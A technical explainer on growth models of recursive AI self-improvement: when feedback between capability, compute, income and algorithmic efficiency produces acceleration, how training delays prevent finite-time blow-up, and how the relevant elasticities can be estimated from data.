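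We can see why these terms belong together by working out how much growth comes back when capability grows by one per cent a year, using invented values. Self-feedback is 0.6, so G is 0.4. The elasticity of capability is 0.8 with respect to efficiency, 0.8 with respect to training compute and 0.2 with respect to data. The elasticity of algorithmic improvement is 0.25 with respect to capability, 0.3 with respect to experimental compute and 0.1 with respect to inference compute. Income rises by 0.2 per cent for each one per cent rise in capability.

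Income then grows by 0.2 per cent a year, and each resource eventually grows at the same rate. Training compute and data together contribute 0.2 per cent a year to capability growth. More capable AI adds 0.25 per cent a year to research growth, and more compute adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 per cent. Dividing the total of 0.33 by the gap of 0.4 gives efficiency growth of 0.825 per cent, which adds 0.66 per cent to capability growth. One per cent of capability growth therefore leads to only 0.2 + 0.66 = 0.86 per cent, so growth fades.

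| Part | Income response 0.2 | Income response 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income through training compute and data | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Income through research compute | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Sum | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| Dominant eigenvalue | 0.94 | 1.10 |

Doubling the response of income to capability doubles both income terms and raises the sum from 0.86 to 1.22, with no change in the algorithms. The eigenvalue crosses one at the same point as the sum but stays closer to one. The sum shows whether growth accelerates, but it is not a feedback exponent, so 1.22 does not mean that the pace rises by 1.22 per cent for each per cent of progress.

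The simplification holds only if self-feedback and the middle term are each below one. If the middle term exceeded one, growth would accelerate through money, chips and data alone, even if nobody improved an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop is self-contained in this sense.

The condition also assumes that doubling income doubles the amount of each resource added per year. This may be close to true for a single company with many suppliers, as long as its purchases don't push up prices. It is less plausible for an entire industry that is short of chips or power, and for data, since twice the budget need not buy twice as much useful text. If doubling income raised the amount of each resource added per year by only 74 per cent (an elasticity of 0.8), both income terms would shrink by a fifth and the total would fall from 1.22 to 1.08. Falling chip prices would have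 the opposite effect.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of only the core loop, which they roughly calculate is currently too weak to sustain acceleration. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model. This effect is ε(Ȧ|I) in the condition above, and an error in it changes the estimated strength of the core loop by the same proportion.

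### When the sum and the eigenvalue agree

The additive exponent of Jafari and colleagues, p_tot, and the eigenvalue look like rival answers to one question, but under a fairly simple condition they give the same verdict. The derivation is this reference's own. Combine compute, data and energy into a single stock of resources, C, and let

dI/dt = I^s C^α and dC/dt = I^y.

Here s is the algorithmic part of p_tot, α is the elasticity of the pace with respect to resources, and y is the percentage by which yearly purchases rise when capability rises by one per cent. The additive exponent is p_tot = s + αu_C, where u_C is the percentage by which the resource stock rises when capability rises by one per cent. u_C differs from y because it covers everything developers have accumulated, not only what they buy in a year.

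Suppose that both stocks follow power laws in time towards the same date T. Capability grows like (T − t)^(−m) and resources like (T − t)^(−n), with m and n positive. The rate of change of such a stock has an exponent one larger in size, so the two equations require

m + 1 = sm + αn and n + 1 = ym.

The resource response u_C is n/m, the ratio of the two growth rates, so dividing the equation for m by m gives 1 + 1/m = s + αu_C. Therefore p_tot is 1 + 1/m, which is above one. Solving both equations gives m = (1 + α) / (s + αy − 1), which is positive exactly when s + αy is greater than one. If s is below one, the dominant eigenvalue of the system exceeds one under the same condition.

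When s + αy is less than one, there is no such date. Both stocks can instead grow as powers of the time since a common starting date, and the same steps give p_tot = 1 − 1/m, with a different positive m. The additive exponent and the eigenvalue therefore fall on the same side of one along these paths. Because s, α and y determine u_C, the analyst cannot choose it freely.

The invented example from the additive view had an algorithmic part, s, of 0.70 and a resource elasticity, α, of about 0.47. If purchases respond to capability with an elasticity, y, of 0.6, then s + αy is 0.98. The stock's response, u_C, is then 0.61, p_tot is 0.986 and the eigenvalue is 0.984. If y is 0.7, s + αy is 1.03, and p_tot and the eigenvalue are both about 1.02. All three measures pass 1 at the same value of y. In this model, an analyst can therefore test for acceleration by checking whether s + αy exceeds 1,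 which requires y rather than the harder quantity u_C.

The shortcut fails if the resource has self-feedback, for instance because existing chips help engineers design better ones. The response of purchases must then be divided by the resource's gap, as the cross-effects were in the software and hardware example. The common date is also a real restriction, which the A2 case study need not meet. The largest eigenvalue in that case study describes an explosion in finance.

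The strength of the loop is also hard to estimate from historical data in practice. Outside investors have paid for much of the growth in compute, so the observed ratio of compute growth to capability growth partly reflects their decisions. If they increase resources at a constant rate and s is below one, p_tot calculated from that ratio settles at exactly one, as in the earlier example with exponential capital. This happens even if capability brings in no money, in which case the eigenvalue in the example is only 0.70. Steady growth therefore gives an exponent of one whatever the strength of the loop. Estimating y requires measuring how much extra spending an improvement in capability causes, with investors' other reasons for spending held fixed.

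### How much automation the network needs

Davidson and colleagues apply the network to the whole economy. In their model, two kinds of feedback counteract diminishing returns. A technological loop connects research sectors, since AI can work on both software and hardware, and progress in either provides more AI labour for both. An economic loop runs through output, part of which pays for more compute and research. Growth becomes explosive when the loops together overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

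Automation determines the strength of the links in the network. When AI takes over a task, investment can multiply the input to that task, which it cannot do with human workers. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an account for general readers, the test for explosive growth uses three inputs: labour's share of income today, the severity of diminishing returns in each technology sector and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. With historical estimates for the first two, automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, while automating 8 per cent doubles long-run growth. The effect of each additional task rises steeply near the threshold.

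In the calibrated network model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. Hardware has had much milder diminishing returns than other sectors, and this advantage compounds in a network. If a sector's flow of ideas is proportional to its research effort, one per cent annual growth in effort can produce five per cent annual progress when the sector's self-feedback is 0.8, compared with one per cent when it is zero.

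The 13 per cent figure depends heavily on how human and AI work combine. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb–Douglas form, which keeps the elasticity of output to AI work fixed however much AI work there is. If AI performs 13 per cent of research tasks, multiplying the supply of AI workers by 1,000 raises research effort by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were instead 0.5, human tasks would become a bottleneck. The same increase would raise effort by only 15 per cent, and further increases would add almost nothing. In that case, the elasticity on the arrow falls towards zero as AI workers become abundant, and the eigenvalue falls with it.

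The authors consider such bottlenecks important and do not treat 13 per cent as a forecast. They show that explosive growth can still occur if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the bottlenecks. Near the threshold, growth may take many decades to diverge. Another calculation, which assumes fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere, produces a singularity within six years, but it leaves out the bottlenecks.

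How fast AI takes over new tasks depends on AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this explicit for AI research by distinguishing capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Efficiency gains are like having more automated researchers, while capability gains open up tasks that no number of earlier systems could have done. The paper objects that the benchmark model leaves out this limit and therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that objection is right, a laboratory could have an enormous supply of AI labour and still have to wait for a capability gain before it could automate the remaining tasks.

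### Narrow and broad capability

A single measure of capability also can't represent the case where AI gets much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow capability, I₁, which contributes to algorithmic research, from a broad capability, I₂, which contributes to the economy. Only I₁ appears in the core loop, so efficiency accelerates if its direct feedback on itself and its feedback through I₁ together exceed one.

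Efficiency could satisfy this condition while most users noticed little change. Broad capability accelerates only if the total still exceeds one when it includes another term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity. This term measures how ε(I₂|A), the benefit of better algorithms to broad capability, changes as algorithms improve.

For example, if the total for efficiency is 1.1 and ε(I₂|A) falls by 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency, the total for broad capability is 0.9. When efficiency has risen tenfold, its growth rate is 26 per cent higher, but each further 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises broad capability by 37 per cent less than at the start. Broad capability therefore grows about a fifth more slowly. A shortage of data on practical work could have this effect if algorithmic optimisation did not depend on such data.

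The division also affects income, because customers pay mainly for broad capability. In a narrow acceleration, the income terms of the three-part condition could therefore stay small while the core loop grew. A developer whose models excelled at optimising code might still need investors' money to buy the next generation of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues admit that the sharp division between the two is a strong simplification. Tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming, could all improve together, and some of them have considerable economic value. Narrow progress might also bring broader gains. For example, a system used only to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost every task.

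### Growth spurts

Even within algorithmic research, AI may help with some components of training and not others. Let A₁ be the efficiency of a component that AI does not improve and A₂ the efficiency of one that it does. If training needs both and their computing costs add, overall efficiency obeys

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ is then the improving component's remaining share of total cost. Suppose each component starts with half the cost and AI improves only the second.

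| Improvement in A₂ | Improvement in A | Elasticity of A to A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1-fold | 1-fold | 0.50 |
| 2-fold | 1.33-fold | 0.33 |
| 10-fold | 1.82-fold | 0.09 |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 0.01 |

Overall efficiency can never more than double, because the unimproved component still uses as many resources as before. This limit also weakens the loop back to research, since a hundredfold better component adds almost nothing to the next model's capability. Any acceleration from such a component is therefore temporary.

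The ceiling is higher if the improving component starts with a larger share of the cost. A 90 per cent share allows a tenfold gain in overall efficiency, about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate. But progress stops accelerating much earlier. Suppose the component has a self-feedback of 0.6, and each 1 per cent gain in overall efficiency raises its flow of improvements by 0.6 per cent through more capable models. Overall progress then accelerates only until the component's share of the cost has fallen from 90 to 87.5 per cent, by which point overall efficiency has risen by only 25 per cent. The growth rate falls over the rest of the tenfold gain.

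AI could start a new spurt of progress by learning to improve the component that limits overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to verify, as in reducing the cost of running a model, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. If architectures hold the largest remaining gains, quick spurts elsewhere would leave architectures as the bottleneck. But the METR note does not present the evidence for this or any other bottleneck as overwhelming, and it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

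## The view that delay matters as much as the exponents

The total-exponent and eigenvalue tests both assume that an improvement helps with the next one as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a better training method helps only after a developer has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work on research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. He argues that models of recursive self-improvement have neglected it, although it largely determines how explosive the growth can be.

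### Growth that outruns any exponential

Suppose capability starts at 2 and squares once a year. It rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in the fourth year. The yearly growth rate climbs from 100 per cent to 300, 1,500 and 25,500 per cent, so this is much faster than exponential growth. After ten years, capability is a number with 309 digits. It is still finite at every date, because only a limited number of squarings have happened by then and squaring a finite number gives another finite number.

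Removing the delay greatly changes the outcome. Each squaring adds I² − I to capability I. If capability instead grows continuously at a yearly rate equal to that gain, dI/dt = I² − I, it goes from 2 to infinity in about 0.69 years, before the first squaring would have finished.

The same contrast appears with a smaller exponent, but it takes longer to develop. The next table compares the earlier equation, using p = 1.5 and a = 0.5, to a version in which the gain of 0.5 × I^1.5 arrives once a year.

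| Year | Continuous gains | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.30 |
| 4 | diverges | 8.76 |
| 6 | – | 72 |
| 8 | – | 4,078 |

A continuous equation is a good approximation as long as capability changes little during one model generation. In this example, capability reaches 16 after three years, and the next doubling takes three and a half months. If training a new model took four months, capability in the equation would from then on double before the latest improvements had reached the next model.

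Shrinking doubling times therefore don't necessarily mean that capability will become infinite at some date. When capability squares every year, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5, and approaches zero, but capability never becomes infinite. Ord gives a milder example, in which monthly growth rises from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30. If that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than any exponential, but the curve has no vertical asymptote, meaning there is no date at which the model predicts infinite capability.

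### What a vertical asymptote requires

If every round adds a finite amount of capability, capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds take place before that date. Ord proves that this requires both that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and that their gains add up to infinity.

Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, which adds up to four years, so computing speed becomes infinite at that date. The same would happen if each round added only one unit of speed, as long as the rounds followed the same schedule.

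Now suppose that the nth round takes 1/n years. The rounds still become as short as we like, but their total length grows without limit. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, and even if each one multiplied capability by a million, capability would still be finite. A vertical asymptote therefore requires generation time to approach zero fast enough that the total length of all the rounds is finite. Any lower limit on generation time, even a few minutes, rules this out.

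Ord thinks researchers have overlooked a class of growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity at a finite date. In continuous models this class is narrow. It includes the earlier example, dI/dt = I ln I, but no equation in which the pace rises as a fixed power of I greater than one. The logarithm could arise if the variable I is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the idea of a technological singularity, found this form more plausible because it avoids infinite capability at a finite date.

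In models with rounds of fixed length, growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote is no longer a narrow class. It occurs whenever the gain per round grows more than proportionally with capability, which is why Ord regards it as the default for an accelerating loop.

As with the ECI, whether growth is faster than exponential depends partly on the scale. In the squaring example, the logarithm of capability doubles each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Whether capability becomes infinite at a finite date depends less on the scale, because a quantity and its logarithm reach infinity together. But some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, if an AI system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100 per cent.

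### Why the continuous theorem does not carry over

The blow-up theorem of Jafari and colleagues assumes that the pace of improvement depends on capability at the same moment. With a fixed delay of T years, the pace depends on capability T years ago:

dI/dt = a × I(t − T)^p.

Over the next T years, the right-hand side depends only on levels that capability has already reached, so it is finite, and capability is still finite at the end of the period. The same reasoning applies to each following period of T years. The theorem remains true, but its condition doesn't hold at every future date in a system with a fixed delay, however large p is.

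Jafari and colleagues also say that they will transfer results about blow-up between continuous and step-by-step models by comparing the two, but they omit the step-by-step theorems for brevity. Yearly squaring shows that the transfer fails when rounds have a fixed length. Squaring a capability I of 2 or more gives at least I + 0.5I², which meets the step-by-step version of their condition with a = 0.5 and p = 2. For a starting capability of 2, their continuous formula would put the blow-up no later than one year after the start, when yearly squaring has raised capability only to 4.

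The transfer works if the rounds become ever shorter and the gain per round shrinks in proportion, as in the derivation of the continuous equation. With rounds of fixed length, an exponent above one still makes growth accelerate, but capability no longer becomes infinite in finite time.

Their economic model does include one kind of delay, a backlog of orders for chips, energy capacity and data that developers convert into usable capacity at a steady rate. But these orders have only an average wait, with no minimum. If the average is six months, about 15 per cent of an order arrives within the first month, some almost at once. A loop with such a backlog could therefore still blow up, whereas one in which every order took at least six months could not.

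### When a small improvement grows

Burtsev studies the less extreme question of whether a development system that gets slightly ahead of its expected path will pull further ahead or fall back toward it. More capable AI makes later research more productive, which tends to increase the lead, but the system has also used up some of the easier improvements, which tends to reduce it.

Burtsev measures capability by the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks, on a logarithmic scale. The recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which research productivity could rise when capability rises by one per cent. Only a fraction χ of this gain survives testing, training and deployment. Frontier hardness, σ, is the percentage by which the productivity of direct research falls as capability rises by one per cent. The ratio that decides whether a small lead grows is

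R_AI = χa/σ.

Suppose σ is 1, a is 2 and three-quarters of the gain survives. With a 1 per cent lead, better AI makes research 1.5 per cent more productive, while harder problems make it 1 per cent less productive. The ratio of the two effects is 1.5, so the lead grows. If only 40 per cent of the gain survived, the ratio would be 0.8 and the lead would fade. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by getting better at testing and using AI-generated ideas, even without more capable models.

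Without delay, this is the same threshold as before. Each one per cent of capability changes the growth rate by χa − σ per cent, so the feedback exponent is 1 + χa − σ. It exceeds one exactly when R_AI does. Delay doesn't move this threshold, but it changes how quickly the lead grows. If ℓ is a small lead, v the pace at which capability is growing and τ the delay, then

dℓ/dt = −vσℓ(t) + vχaℓ(t − τ).

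Extra compute from outside the loop raises v. Since v multiplies both terms, faster research strengthens the feedback and the hardening by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Burtsev therefore claims that more compute can speed up progress without moving the system across the threshold.

The following table uses the ratio of 1.5 and a delay of half a year. The calculation tracks how the lead changes while holding the pace fixed at its initial value, about 2.7-fold growth a year.

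| Research pace | Lead doubles in, without delay | Lead doubles in, with delay |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 17 months | 28 months |
| 10 times faster | 1.7 months | 12 months |
| 100 times faster | 5 days | 10.5 months |

With the delay, no amount of extra speed can make the lead double in less than about ten months. The limiting growth rate is ln(R_AI)/τ, so the lead grows by a factor of R_AI over each delay τ. To go faster, a developer has to increase R_AI or shorten the delay.

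This limit is closely related to Ord's result. If the ratio R_AI and the delay stay constant, growth speeds itself up until the delay is the main constraint. The logarithm of capability then grows by a factor of roughly R_AI during each delay. With a ratio of 2 and a delay of one year, capability approximately squares every year, as in the first example.

Burtsev's claim about compute applies only when the money for it comes from outside the loop. If more capable AI earns that money, the extra compute is part of the recursive gain and raises the ratio. Burtsev also accepts that compute could affect the loop by letting researchers test and use more AI-generated ideas. Even outside money could bring the crossing forward, because the surviving fraction, χ, may rise with capability, and faster progress would reach the necessary level sooner.

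Burtsev assumes that research becomes harder without limit as capability approaches a fixed frontier, so the ratio eventually falls below one. The simulations use illustrative thresholds for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly competent AI, and for a much more capable superintelligence. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years and superintelligence a further 72. In a scenario with weak feedback, the ratio never exceeds one, but AGI still arrives 2.7 years earlier and superintelligence 22 years earlier.

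In the strongest scenario, superintelligence arrives 0.45 years after AGI, which is shorter than the assumed delay of half a year. Systems at the AGI level therefore have no time to contribute to superintelligence, which comes entirely from the work of earlier systems. Burtsev presents these figures as demonstrations of the mechanism and has no direct estimates of the gain, the hardness or the surviving fraction.

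### How long the loops take

The delays differ greatly between channels. Ord estimates that it takes roughly decades to design a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology, months to design better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and seconds to redesign the software scaffold through which a model uses tools. The shortest loops offer little room for improvement if nothing else changes. A fixed model can redesign its scaffold many times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly.

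Eth and Davidson (2025) say in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that training an AI system from scratch takes months. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that experiments also cause delay, because many of the calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening a single experiment takes a technical advance, such as faster chips.

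Burtsev assumes that an improvement in capability takes half a year in total to make research more productive. In other scenarios, the assumed delay is 0.3 years for laboratories with rapid internal development and one year for rival blocs that have to reproduce each other's advances. Ord recommends that frontier laboratories report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

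Chip orders, data centres and power supplies depend on manufacturing and construction. Burtsev represents these as a limit on the capability developers can deploy. In one illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, while the available compute grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year. If developers have twice the compute they need when they reach AGI, the remaining 50-fold increase takes nearly 16 years. Without the limit, they would reach superintelligence in about 12 years.

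Because of these differences in delay, two systems with the same total exponent for algorithms and reinvestment could accelerate at very different speeds, depending on how much each channel contributes to it. With a ratio of 1.5, a small lead needs at least 1.7 delays to double, which is about seven months for a four-month software loop but more than five years for a three-year loop through chips and buildings.

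### Whether automation can shorten the delay

The generation time could become shorter. Eth and Davidson argue that developers may find ways around long training runs. Better algorithms can also shorten the runs, so each round of improvement can make the next one faster.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this for a period of accelerating software progress after AI has fully automated AI research. Forethought finds that if the initial training run takes 100 days, retraining makes this period about three times as long, and the period lasts more than ten months unless the model uses very extreme values. If the initial run takes 30 days, the period is about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. A simpler analysis in the same paper gives a smaller slowdown because it assumes that training runs are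 already very short when the period begins. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note in which it has less confidence.

Ord agrees that automation could cut generation times substantially but doubts that it could bring them arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the first round takes 100 days, each later round is 10 per cent shorter, and no round can take less than ten days. If each round raises capability by 20 per cent, capability at first grows fast enough to almost double in a year. The rounds reach their minimum length after about two and a half years, when capability is growing nearly 800-fold a year. Growth then continues at that exponential rate until some other limit slows it. Without the ten-day minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into 1,000 days.

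A minimum generation time could therefore rule out a vertical asymptote but still allow an enormous acceleration. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress each year.

How far the delay can fall also depends on how well AI researchers can divide up their work. Trammell argues that any given set of tools limits how much research effort is useful at one time. If the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. To find out which case applies, Trammell proposes giving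 larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring when extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work.

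## How exponents are estimated, and why trending data mislead

Every test for acceleration described so far depends on elasticities that nobody observes directly. Researchers can infer them from the slopes of log-transformed data, ratios of growth rates, laboratories' spending on each input, or experiments that change one input at a time. Such experiments come closest to the definition of an elasticity, but most of the available evidence is time series in which all the inputs grow together.

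### Slopes of logged series

If Y is proportional to X^e, then ln Y rises by e for each unit of ln X, so the elasticity is the slope of a line on logarithmic axes. Two observations are enough to calculate it:

e = ln(Y₂/Y₁) / ln(X₂/X₁).

If ten times as much compute doubles the pace of improvement, the elasticity is ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.30. This assumes that nothing else affecting the pace changed.

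Jafari and colleagues apply the method to the whole loop. They propose fitting the line

ln(dI/dt) = c + p ln I

to a moving window of observations, which gives an estimate of the feedback exponent, p̂, and its standard error, s. They then test the hypothesis that p is at most one and reject it if p̂ − zs is greater than one. For a test that wrongly rejects the hypothesis no more than 5 per cent of the time, z is 1.645. An estimate of 1.3 passes this test if s is 0.1 but not if s is 0.2.

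The number of independent observations the test needs is roughly

m = (z + z′)²σ² / (δ²τ²),

where δ is the amount by which p exceeds one, σ the scatter in the logged pace, τ the spread in logged capability, and z′ depends on how often the test should detect a real excess. Suppose capability triples over the window and the scatter is 0.3. Detecting an exponent of 1.5 four times out of five then takes about 22 observations, but detecting 1.1 takes about 550. Running the benchmarks more often would not help much, because scores taken a week apart are not independent.

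Jafari and colleagues also say that failing to reject the hypothesis, together with a physical ceiling on the pace, certifies that there will be no blow-up. But a suitable ceiling would rule out blow-up by itself, and the failure to reject adds nothing. If the true exponent were 1.3 and the standard error 0.4, the test would miss the acceleration about four times in five. Evidence of safety would require rejecting the opposite hypothesis, that p is at least one.

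Even a precisely estimated slope may not measure the strength of the feedback loop, because steady exponential growth funded by outside investors gives a slope of one however weak the feedback is.

### The ratio of growth rates

The return to research can be calculated from two growth rates if algorithmic efficiency grows steadily. Let total research effort, R, take the place of the number of researchers in Jones's equation. The growth rate of efficiency is then g_A = R^λ/A^β. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

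d ln g_A/dt = λg_R − βg_A,

where g_R is the growth rate of effort. The left-hand side is zero when efficiency grows at a constant rate, and therefore

λ/β = g_A/g_R.

If efficiency grows by 90 per cent a year and effort by 60 per cent, both as continuous rates, the return to research is 1.5.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough estimates. It can mislead when growth is not steady, especially if λ is small. Suppose the true return is 1, and effort and efficiency have both been growing at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year. Growth in effort then doubles to 100 per cent, and growth in efficiency takes time to catch up. Over the next three years, the ratio of average growth rates is 0.79 if λ is 1, 0.67 if λ is 0.5 and 0.57 if λ is 0.2.

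Cunningham and colleagues consider the steady historical record a reasonable basis for the method, but don't expect it to work if AI pushes research off its steady path. That may already be happening. They quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

It is also unclear what to count as effort. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, a researcher studying chess programs could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. If efficiency and the narrow count both double every year, the return is one. If the broad count grows by only 26 per cent a year, the same progress implies a return of three. Fitting the equation to data often doesn't settle the choice. Erdil and colleagues find that in many practical cases no measure of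 effort fits significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

More elaborate statistical methods estimate λ and β separately. The equation has three unknown constants, so these methods need efficiency measurements from at least four dates, even if the data are perfect. With noisy data, the estimates also depend substantially on assumptions about how the noise enters the equation.

### Cost shares

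Spending can reveal elasticities if a laboratory buys its inputs as cheaply as possible. Suppose it wants to achieve a given research effort R from inputs X₁, X₂ and so on, at prices p₁, p₂ and so on. At the lowest cost, the last dollar spent on each input must add the same amount to R. In symbols,

p_i = μ × ∂R/∂X_i,

where μ is the cost of one more unit of effort. Multiplying by X_i gives the laboratory's spending on that input, and dividing by total spending gives its cost share:

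S_i = X_i(∂R/∂X_i) / Σ_j X_j(∂R/∂X_j).

If doubling every input doubles R, the sum in the denominator equals R, and the share equals the elasticity ε(R|X_i). Assuming this loses no generality, because researchers can define the index R as they like. Any diminishing returns to overall effort then appear in λ.

Research effort therefore grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends 40 per cent of its research budget on staff, 50 per cent on experimental compute and 10 per cent on inference for AI researchers. If these inputs grow at continuous rates of 50, 120 and 200 per cent a year, effort grows at 20 + 60 + 20 = 100 per cent a year. Growth in total research spending minus growth in input prices should give the same rate.

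Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the effect of capability on research. They treat the number of effective AI researchers as C_N × I^κ, where C_N is inference compute and κ measures how far better models can make up for fewer copies. The elasticity of research effort to capability is then κ times inference's share of spending, and almost no data exist on that share.

Cunningham and colleagues say that even if laboratories do not minimise cost, the cost shares still reflect what the laboratories believe about the value of each input. They call this a bound, but it doesn't give an upper or lower limit on the elasticity unless we know which way the beliefs are wrong. Shortages cause errors even when the beliefs are right. Suppose compute takes half the budget, but the laboratory cannot buy all the chips it wants and would pay twice the current price for more. Valued at that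 higher price, compute counts for 1 and the other inputs for 0.5, so the elasticity of effort to compute is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, rather than the cost share of 0.5. Laboratories may also hire people now for projects that will start later, so this year's shares need not match this year's research.

### Experiments that vary one input

A controlled experiment can vary one input while holding the others fixed, as the definition of an elasticity requires. Suppose similar research teams receive the same staff, data and time, but some get four times as much experimental compute. If those teams make 16 units of progress in cutting training costs while the others make 10, the elasticity of progress with respect to compute is ln 1.6 / ln 4, or about 0.34.

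Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each team gets. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest replacing the human researchers with AI agents. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both would be cheaper still, but it would again measure beliefs.

The NanoGPT experiment mentioned earlier varied how much money AI agents could spend, but it was not a full experiment of this kind. The agents' curve came from a single run, and the cost of human progress, about $2,500 for each 1 per cent speed-up, came from interviews with contributors.

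An experiment also has to resemble the research it is meant to inform. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster at the largest training scales than at small ones, so an elasticity from small models may not apply to large ones. Short experiments can measure how much a larger team discovers in a month, which gives λ, but not how much harder discoveries become over the following years. The return to research also depends on this second quantity, β, which takes a longer record to estimate.

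### Inputs that grow together

Jafari and colleagues define the elasticity to compute as the slope of the pace against compute when capability, data and energy are held fixed. But these three were not fixed in the historical record. Laboratories bought more chips, collected more data, used more electricity and hired more people at the same time.

Suppose compute grew fourfold a year and data twofold, so that ln D always rose half as fast as ln C, and suppose the pace of improvement doubled each year. With α as the elasticity to compute and β as the elasticity to data, any pair of values that satisfies

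α + 0.5β = 0.5

fits the record perfectly. The next table shows three such pairs, along with their contributions to the feedback exponent if a one per cent gain in capability brings in 0.6 per cent more compute but only 0.1 per cent more data.

| Elasticity to compute | Elasticity to data | Contribution to the feedback exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

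More years of the same growth would not show which pair is right. The pairs make the same prediction only while compute and data grow in their old proportions, and a closed loop would probably change those proportions.

In practice, the inputs are not perfectly correlated, so a regression can estimate a separate exponent for each. But each estimate depends on the small part of that input's variation that the other inputs do not share. If compute and data have a correlation of 0.98, the standard errors of their estimated exponents are five times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated.

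Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how much an estimate can depend on a single trending variable. The paper uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily laboratories can replace researchers with research compute. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the laboratories used more of it per employee. The size of this response gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so compute and researchers replace each other easily.

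Larger models may also need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu run a second regression on the same 27 observations, this time controlling for training compute. The estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that the two inputs cannot replace each other at all, which is the opposite of what the first regression suggests.

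The way Whitfill and Wu measure research compute makes the second result even harder to interpret. Lacking yearly figures, they assumed that every laboratory always used one third as much compute for research as for training. Research compute per employee is then training compute divided by three times the headcount. Once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount is left to explain, so the −0.10 reflects how headcount moved with relative prices and contains no separate information about research compute. They call research compute their coarsest variable and warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. They also warn of simultaneity bias, which arises when each variable affects the other, for example if a laboratory's own hiring pushes up wages.

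Older studies of innovation across whole economies disagree widely too. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates, from 0.02 to 1.44, of the elasticity of new ideas to the stock of existing ones, although different countries and measures of innovation explain some of the spread. At 1.44, ideas would sustain accelerating growth even without AI.

### Efficiency as what is left over

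Researchers rarely measure algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually estimate how much effective compute a model's capability implies, divide by the compute used to train it, and attribute the ratio to algorithms. Economists similarly measure a country's productivity growth as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain.

If effective compute has risen 12-fold and training compute fourfold, efficiency appears to have tripled. If training compute instead rose sixfold, efficiency doubled. If research effort tripled over the same period, this correction lowers the estimated return to research from 1 to 0.63. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024. Gains from better training data are also counted as efficiency unless researchers measure them separately.

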